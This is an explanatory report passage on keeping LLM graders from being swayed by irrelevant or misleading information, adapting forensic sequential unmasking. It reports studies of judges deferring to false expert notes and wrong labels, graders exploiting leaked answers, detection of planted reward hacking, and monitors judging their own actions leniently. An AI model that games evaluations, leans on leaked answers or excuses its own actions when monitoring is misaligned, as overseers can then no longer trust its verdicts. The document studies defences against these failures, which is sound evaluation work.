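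Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question an expert has to answer. A detective needs to know about a confession, for example, but a forensic examiner may not. A laboratory can handle this by appointing a case manager, who talks to the police, reads the whole file and gives each examiner only the information they need. The case manager can still notice when an examiner is missing a fact that would matter.

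Filtering out irrelevant facts would not have prevented the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, because nobody can compare two prints without seeing both. Linear sequential unmasking deals with relevant information that can still bias. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the procedure has three stages:

1. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene alone and records its distinctive features.
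2. The examiner then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two.
3. The examiner documents any change to the first analysis, and the procedure limits which changes are allowed.

Revisions are limited because a written first analysis would achieve little if the examiner could freely rewrite it, but some are allowed because a comparison can reveal a real oversight. An evidence line-up is a related safeguard. The examiner must pick the matching sample from several, including some from people known to have no connection to the crime, so merely expecting a match doesn't help the examiner choose.

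An expanded version of the procedure covers expert decisions that don't involve a comparison. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts start with the evidence itself and then receive other relevant facts in an order based on how likely each fact is to bias them and how objective and relevant it is. A forensic pathologist, for example, would examine the body before reading anything else about the case.

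### The objection that context improves accuracy

Some examiners object that they need the context to get the right answer. This argument is strong in forensic pathology, because a drowned body can look much the same after an accident, a suicide or a murder, and a farewell note may be the best evidence of which it was. Hróbjartsson and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection in medicine, where some people see blinded assessment as "directly mistaken".

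The objection holds when the expert's job is to reach the best conclusion from everything available. If the pathologist must state the manner of death, the note belongs in the file. Withholding it would make the answer worse, just as hiding the source document would make a grader worse at checking a summary.

The case for giving an expert context is weaker when someone else will combine the expert's finding with the rest of the evidence. Suppose a fingerprint examiner is unsure about a blurred print and declares a match because the suspect confessed. The examiner may well be right more often this way, but the jury then counts the confession twice, once on its own and once through the fingerprint. If the confession was false, the jury can no longer use the fingerprint to discover that.

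Sequential unmasking partly reconciles the two positions, because the expert eventually sees the relevant context and the record shows what that context changed. The method is harder to apply when the evidence doesn't come in separate pieces. *Decision-making at the crime scene* says it remains unclear how investigators could follow the expanded procedure at a crime scene, and found no current guidelines on what they should be told before they arrive. Dutch team leaders recognised the problem but relied on their investigators to stay objective.

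### What carries over to automated graders

Dror's team had to wait years for examiners to forget their earlier decisions. A language model that starts a new session has no memory of its previous verdict, so a builder can have the same grader judge the same run with and without the agent's name on the same afternoon. This is a closer comparison than two assessors judging one patient, because the assessors were different people. Builders can therefore measure how an item affects their own grader, and have less reason to rely on an average from other people's graders. The conflict between the medical studies suggests that such an average might not apply to their grader.

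However, the new session doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Unlike a second fingerprint examiner, who has had a different career from the first, a second copy of a model has the same training and will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

The medical finding about agreement does apply to automated graders. Suppose two agents each succeed on 100 of 200 tasks, and a grader that is shown their names wrongly passes six failed runs by the more famous one. Its verdicts would match a blinded grader's on 394 of 400 runs, or 98.5%, yet the famous agent would lead by three percentage points. Builders should check which agent the differing verdicts favor, as well as how many verdicts differ.

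Task relevance also applies to automated grading, where the task is to answer the question put to the grader. An ordinary program can act as the case manager by assembling the prompt from the stored run. But the program follows rules written in advance, so it won't add an extra document when an unusual run calls for one, as a human case manager could. Sequential unmasking needs more adaptation, because a model that reads its first verdict in the same conversation is in a different position from one that starts afresh.

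A blinded grader may recognise what the builder tried to hide, as reviewers who know a paper's topic may recognise its authors. Asking the grader to guess the hidden information tests for this, and the test is easier to run on a model than on a person. Le Goues and colleagues worried that asking reviewers to name the authors might prompt them to think about authorship when they otherwise wouldn't. A builder can ask the grader to guess in a separate session, where the question can't affect the verdict, and compare its answers with chance.

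Passing this test is only partly reassuring, because a grader can favour a familiar style without being able to name the author, as the judges in Li and colleagues' experiments did.

Starting a new session doesn't erase what a grader learned in training. A reviewer who has already read a draft can tell the editor, who can find someone else, but a grader may have seen a public benchmark's tasks and answers during training without the builder knowing. Builders can avoid this, as Gloire and Mitra did, by using material newer than the model's training data.

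## Warnings, redaction and staged disclosure

A builder who finds that some item sways a grader can tell the grader to ignore it, can remove it from the prompt, or can withhold it until the grader has recorded a first verdict. An instruction takes only one line and no change to the software, but the grader still sees the item.

### Telling a judge to ignore an earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the judge's prompt in their anchoring study. One warned the judge to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision labels, and ended with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." The other told the judge to work through the rubric step by step, giving evidence for each criterion, before scoring. They tested both on one text, the summary about relativity, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 1,500 calls in total.

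| Prompt | Average score without metadata | Average score with metadata | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

Neither addition reduced the drop, and step-by-step reasoning made it larger. With the warning, the size of the earlier score barely affected the new one, but the judge still marked the text down whenever the metadata appeared.

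The warning also raised the score when there was no metadata to ignore, so a fair test has to include the warning in both prompts, with and without metadata. Comparing only the scores with metadata, which rose from 3.82 to 4.04, would wrongly suggest that the warning had reversed half the drop caused by the metadata.

The warning worked better on the compliance labels. These are the results for the 219 cases in which the researchers invented a wrong earlier label:

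| Prompt | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the wrong label | Correct verdicts changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

With the warning, the average loss of accuracy disappeared, although the margin of error is about five points either way. The judge still switched to the invented label in seven cases it had judged correctly without the label, but changes in the other direction cancelled these out. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy even when there was no label, and it is unclear from the data whether it made the judge easier or harder to sway.

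The results were less favourable on the 222 cases that the old classifier had got wrong. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of them when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11% when it did. With the warning, these figures rose to 30% and 23%, and with step-by-step reasoning they were 37% and 23%. Even with these additions, the judge corrected fewer errors when it saw the wrong label.

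### Warning a judge that a record has gaps

A builder may want the grader to be cautious with information that is usually right but incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests whether a warning achieves this. Four judges checked answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer documents had replaced. The judges always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Most prompts also included a line from a list of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half of its entries, so the line wrongly read "in force" for 24 replaced documents.

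The table shows how many of those 24 faulty citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No list | List says "in force" | Same line, presented as an unverified note | Same line, with a warning that the list has gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back their earlier mistakes. The test included 48 older documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced, and the list was correct about these. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of them without the list, none with the list, and eight again with both the list and the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged six, none and six under the same conditions. The warning seems to have made the judges stop using the list, but the builder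 would have wanted them to weigh it against the documents.

A different addition let the judge report that the list and the documents disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this option on 14 of the 24 faulty citations, and no other judge used it on more than three. For some models, letting the judge report a conflict can reveal a doubt that a plain pass would hide. These were short texts with two documents to compare, and an agent's run would have many more places where a conflict could go unnoticed.

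### What a guard line costs

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on agent runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and a confident note from a supposed expert in the system prompt:

- A guard line told the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or hostile, and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- An evidence checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements, cite an observed fact for each, and pass the run only if every requirement had such support.
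- A learned skill was a short set of rules, such as "verify, don't trust", which the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs.
- A fail audit was a second pass, without tools, that overturned a failing verdict if the judge hadn't cited a specific failure it had observed.

A remedy that stops the judge from following false notes may also stop it from following true ones. The earlier break-even formula combines the two effects. For a grader that is right 80% of the time without the note, the review has to be right this often to leave accuracy unchanged:

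without a remedy: 0.8 × 0.18 / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.144 / 0.204 ≈ 71%

with the guard line: 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.12) = 0.040 / 0.064 ≈ 63%

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Break-even accuracy of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 71% |
| Guard line | 5% | 12% | 63% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 71% |
| Fail audit | 16% | 29% | 69% |

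The evidence checklist made results worse by this measure, because it blocked many true corrections and few false ones. The learned skill blocked true and false corrections in about equal proportion. The fail audit kept nearly all the true corrections but blocked few false ones, perhaps because a judge that defers to an expert can usually find something specific to cite. The audit also never examined passing verdicts.

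A lower break-even point doesn't mean that the guard line always helps. The next table applies the same rates to reviewers of different quality.

| Reviewer is right | Grader's accuracy with the review | Grader's accuracy with the review and the guard line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| 70% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 81.8% |

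The guard line reduces the harm from poor reviewers, but it also makes the grader underuse the advice of good ones. The two columns are equal when the reviewer is right about 74% of the time. Above about 82%, the team would do better to use the review alone. An unguarded grader with the review beats both the grader alone and the reviewer alone only when the reviewer is right 71% to 82% of the time, and then by at most two percentage points.

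Like the formula, these figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the grader's. They also assume that Sonnet's flip rates carry over to other graders and to ordinary reviews, which rarely sound as confident as the expert's note. Rounding in the published rates alone could put the 63% anywhere from 59% to 66%. The 18% is higher than the 11% for all of Sonnet's runs in the main experiment but close to the plain average of its rates on the five datasets, so the researchers may have given each dataset equal weight here.

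Brown and colleagues call their results an "optimistic bound" because they knew the threat was a false expert when they wrote the guard line and the learned skill. A builder who doesn't know which item will mislead the grader can't write such a precise instruction.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

A model told to ignore a fact has to work out what it would have decided without knowing it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this using 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also gave each model a version that mentioned neither, which showed what it would decide without the information.

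The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from those truly blind answers. Distance is measured in the logarithm of the odds of answering "yes", so a distance of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
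| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full description, then a cleaned version to judge alone | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions mostly narrowed the average gap between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the answers given blind. Asking a model to imagine not knowing worked worst. Even a cleaned description helped little while the full one was still in the conversation.

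Unlike a person, a model can put the question to a copy of itself that never had the information. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. When they gave both models the answer from a properly blinded copy, the models usually followed it. Their answers were closer to the truly blind ones than when they had only the full description, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

The models were less reliable when they had to prepare the copy's prompt themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, or to imagine not knowing them, they consulted a copy in only 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 never mentioned the person's race or gender in these prompts, but when told to ignore them, it left in a gendered pronoun a third of the time.

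Self-blinding also left the first model free to overrule its copy. In a second test, the models had to take sides in disputes between the user and someone else, after consulting a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. The bias towards the user shrank but didn't disappear. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't.

The tests used two older models and no grading tasks. A builder who already knows which fact to hide from a grader can skip the informed model and use the blind copy's verdict directly. Self-blinding is more useful when nobody knows in advance what needs hiding, but then the model has to recognise the biasing fact and remove it properly. The model also tends to follow the copy, so a copy that lacked necessary evidence would probably mislead it.

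### Removing fields from a run

With redaction, the builder removes the item before the grader sees the run. Deleting one field from a template is easy, but the same fact may appear elsewhere in a long record. In the login example, the grader could still learn it in several ways.

| Withheld item | Where it could come back | How the builder could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | A file called "claude_notes", or the author line of a saved code change | Replace every name with one neutral label |
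| Benchmark score | The closing lines of a log from the benchmark's own tests | Leave out that log but keep the tests the agent ran |
| Earlier review | A folder called "attempt_3", or the agent's remark that a reviewer rejected its last fix | Rename the folder and cut the fact from the remark |
| Use of the verdict | A planning document in a workspace the grader can search | Remove the document from the grader's copy |

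Redaction can also destroy evidence. If a program gives every file a random name, the grader can't tell that the agent edited something in the tests folder. If it deletes every sentence that mentions a test result, it may delete the agent's admission that it weakened a test. The builder should cut only the fact that needs hiding and mark the gap, so that the grader doesn't mistake the missing text for something the agent left out.

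A file name can change a judge's score even when the text is identical. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models score four texts for writing quality from 0 to 10, under names such as "Document", "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Claude". Each model scored every combination 152 times. Average scores differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points between groups of labels such as human and AI, but the effect on a single text was sometimes much larger.

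| Judge | Largest difference between two names on the same text |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.85 |

Sonnet's average scores for its best and worst texts were only 1.9 points apart, so 0.85 is a large difference. The direction also varied between texts. Compared with rival models' names, Claude's name lowered Sonnet's score for a book extract by 0.56 points and raised its score for an exam answer by 0.75. A builder who averaged over many texts could conclude that the name hardly mattered. The service Popov used removed names from uploaded files, so he had to put the file name in the prompt. A grader that opens the file with a tool might react differently.

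Writing style is harder to remove than a name. Popov also had the judges score 90 texts the three model families had written. With a neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon still gave their own families' texts 0.34 and 0.55 points more than the other scores predicted, while Sonnet gave its own 0.28 points less. Having another model rewrite the work can weaken this bias, as it did in the experiments on preference leakage. For a coding agent, though, a rewrite might repair or break the code the grader is supposed to assess.

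Redaction can't remove what the grader learned in training. *DCR* (2025) describes a form of contamination in which a model knows facts about a benchmark, such as how common each label is. In its example, 70% of the sentences in a dataset are neutral, so a model that recognises the dataset may lean towards "neutral". A grader that recognises a famous coding benchmark could similarly lean towards the usual result for a given task.

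### How CHERRL's logs were cleaned

CHERRL's raw training logs contain the answer that the detectors were supposed to find. Anyone with a log of both the original reward and the reward including the bonus could find the planted flaw by subtracting one from the other. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their main detector a cleaned copy of the logs.

| Kept | Removed |
|---|---|
| Training step | Reward without the bonus |
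| Prompt and response | The bonus and each judge's separate score |
| Task rubric | Markers showing which responses had the planted feature |
| Total reward, rescaled | The estimated onset of the hacking |
| | Other detectors' results |

They also renamed the runs with letters, since a folder called "self-praise" would have revealed the flaw. The detector sees the total reward but no record of which part of it was undeserved. This is sensible, because a developer watching a real training run would have the same information.

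The same researchers hid different fields from human raters. Five of the paper's authors rated how visible the planted feature was in 120 responses, without seeing the training step, the reward, the estimated onset or one another's ratings. They were given a definition of the feature because they needed one to look for it. All five gave the same rating to 85 responses. The detector needed the step number to estimate when the hacking began, but showing it to the raters might have led them to expect more of the feature in later steps.

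Even with a cleaned log, the detector still had hints from its tools, which included checks for known signs of reward hacking. The team that planted the flaws also built those tools, so the detector may be better at finding these flaws than ones its builders hadn't thought of.

### When leaked answers make a grader look good

A leak can also inflate the accuracy that a builder measures. Suppose a grader can judge 75% of login fixes correctly from the evidence, and 40% of the stored runs contain a line with the benchmark's own result. (The figures are invented.) If the grader copies that line whenever it appears, its measured accuracy is

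0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%

On new runs without the line, the grader will be right only 75% of the time. The builder might also choose the wrong grader, because one that copies well could outscore one that investigates well.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) found leaks of this kind in a benchmark built from court registries, where models had to classify cases and the text sometimes contained the name of the correct label. Masking the label names lowered the scores of eight of nine models by up to 48 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 4. The leak had raised the models' scores and hidden differences between them. The models were classifying legal texts rather than grading work, but a grader that sees a leaked verdict could use the same shortcut.

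Surface features can leak whether an answer is right, even without words like "correct". In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier used six such features to separate right answers from wrong ones in HaluEval's questions, with an area under the curve of 0.973. It worked partly because right and wrong answers differed in length. Kumar and colleagues' judge, given no source material or reference answer, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.645 on the same questions, so it seems to have made little use of such features. A grader trained on the dataset could exploit them far more.

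*Multi-Legal-Bench* recommends reporting two baselines and a masked score. For a grader of coding runs, the first baseline would be the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict, and the second would be the accuracy of a program that searches for words such as "passed". The masked score would be the grader's score on the same runs with those words removed. If the keyword program does almost as well as the grader, the test provides little evidence about the grader's judgment.

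Other tests look for leaks in the software that assembles the prompt. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) describes two:

- The canary test puts a unique, meaningless string in every cell that holds a correct answer, then searches for those strings in everything sent to the judge and everything that comes back.
- The label-permutation test rewrites all the correct answers and checks that the requests to the judge remain identical, byte for byte.

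Both tests take little effort and give a definite answer, but they catch only leaks from the stored answers, so they would miss an agent's remark that the benchmark had accepted its fix. *Value Probes* (2026) proposes checks that could catch some of these other leaks, for a judge that rates how strongly a conversation shows a certain behaviour. One compares the judge's scores before and after the researcher removes names, identifiers and instructions about the experiment. The other gives the judge the set-up without the tested model's replies. Since there is no behaviour to rate, the scores should be at the bottom of the scale. In the login example, a grader that receives the bug report and file names but no work from the agent shouldn't be able to predict which runs passed.

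### Recording a verdict before the reveal

Staged disclosure suits items that are sometimes useful and sometimes misleading. It adapts the forensic practice of examining the trace before the suspect's sample. For a reviewer's note on the login fix, it could work like this:

1. A program assembles the run without the note. The grader returns a verdict, its confidence and the evidence it relied on.
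2. The program saves this verdict in a log that allows additions but no edits.
3. The program reveals the note, and the grader gives a second verdict. If the verdict changes, the grader has to cite the part of the run that justifies the change.
4. The program saves the second verdict next to the first and flags any difference.

The builder should decide beforehand which verdict counts. In a benchmark, the first verdict could stand, and the second could be used only to measure the note's influence. If the goal is to decide whether to install the fix, the second could replace the first if a person or a program confirms the evidence behind the change, because a change with no new evidence looks like deference to the note.

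Splitting the roles gives a stronger separation, because the grader never sees the note and someone else examines the grader's disagreements with the reviewer. Suppose the grader is right on 80% of 1,000 runs, the reviewer is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The table compares this setup with one where the grader reads the review first and defers to it as often as Sonnet did without a guard line.

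| | Grader judges without the review | Grader reads the review first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements to examine | 380 | 295 |
| Runs on which both are wrong | 60 | 103 |

If a person resolves every disagreement correctly, the final verdicts are 94% accurate in the first arrangement and 90% in the second. Reading the review first saves 85 checks, but it turns 43 of the grader's correct verdicts into shared mistakes that nobody examines.

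In staged disclosure, if the grader gives its second verdict in the same conversation as its first, the first can anchor the second. The grader may also favor the first verdict because it is its own, much as the monitors in Khullar and colleagues' experiments judged their own actions more leniently. Getting the second verdict from a new session that doesn't see the first avoids both problems, but some verdicts will then differ by chance, so the builder needs several at each stage.

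### What evaluators do in practice

Some evaluators already use parts of this procedure. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), three models from different families rated descriptions of short animations without knowing which system had written them. The researchers stored the ratings in a form that would reveal later tampering. They also listed what each rater saw, including the type of animation and a sentence about what it was meant to show, as in the original test for people.

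*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses a different term for the result when items can't be blinded. A clinician checked 70 items from a study of AI-written medical notes. In one part, each item showed the fact and quotation that a model had extracted, which was the verdict under review. The study calls the clinician's agreement there "endorsement". The same term would fit a second grader that agrees with the first after reading its verdict.

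Reporting standards don't yet cover much of this. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, on topics such as the full prompt, reference material, cost and known limits. None of the questions covers what the builder withheld from the judge and why, or whether the judge recorded a verdict before seeing more, though readers can work out some of this from a published prompt.

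The full sequence of blind verdict, reveal, second verdict and logged change appears to be untested on language-model graders. The closest experiment, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), is in medicine. A model receives part of a patient's record and gives a diagnosis, requests more evidence or defers. The first prompt doesn't reveal how much evidence remains hidden, so the model can't use that as a clue. If it requests more evidence, it receives one more item and makes a final choice. The researchers compare the item it requested with one drawn at random from the same record to test whether it requests the right evidence.

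A model that requests more evidence hasn't yet given a diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether models keep a recorded verdict when they should change it. Human reviewers mostly revised theirs in Liu and colleagues' experiment with the frozen chart, but they were correcting an obvious technical fault. Nobody has measured whether recording a verdict first makes a grader less likely to be misled by a false expert, or whether it also makes the grader reject the true corrections that made the note worth showing.
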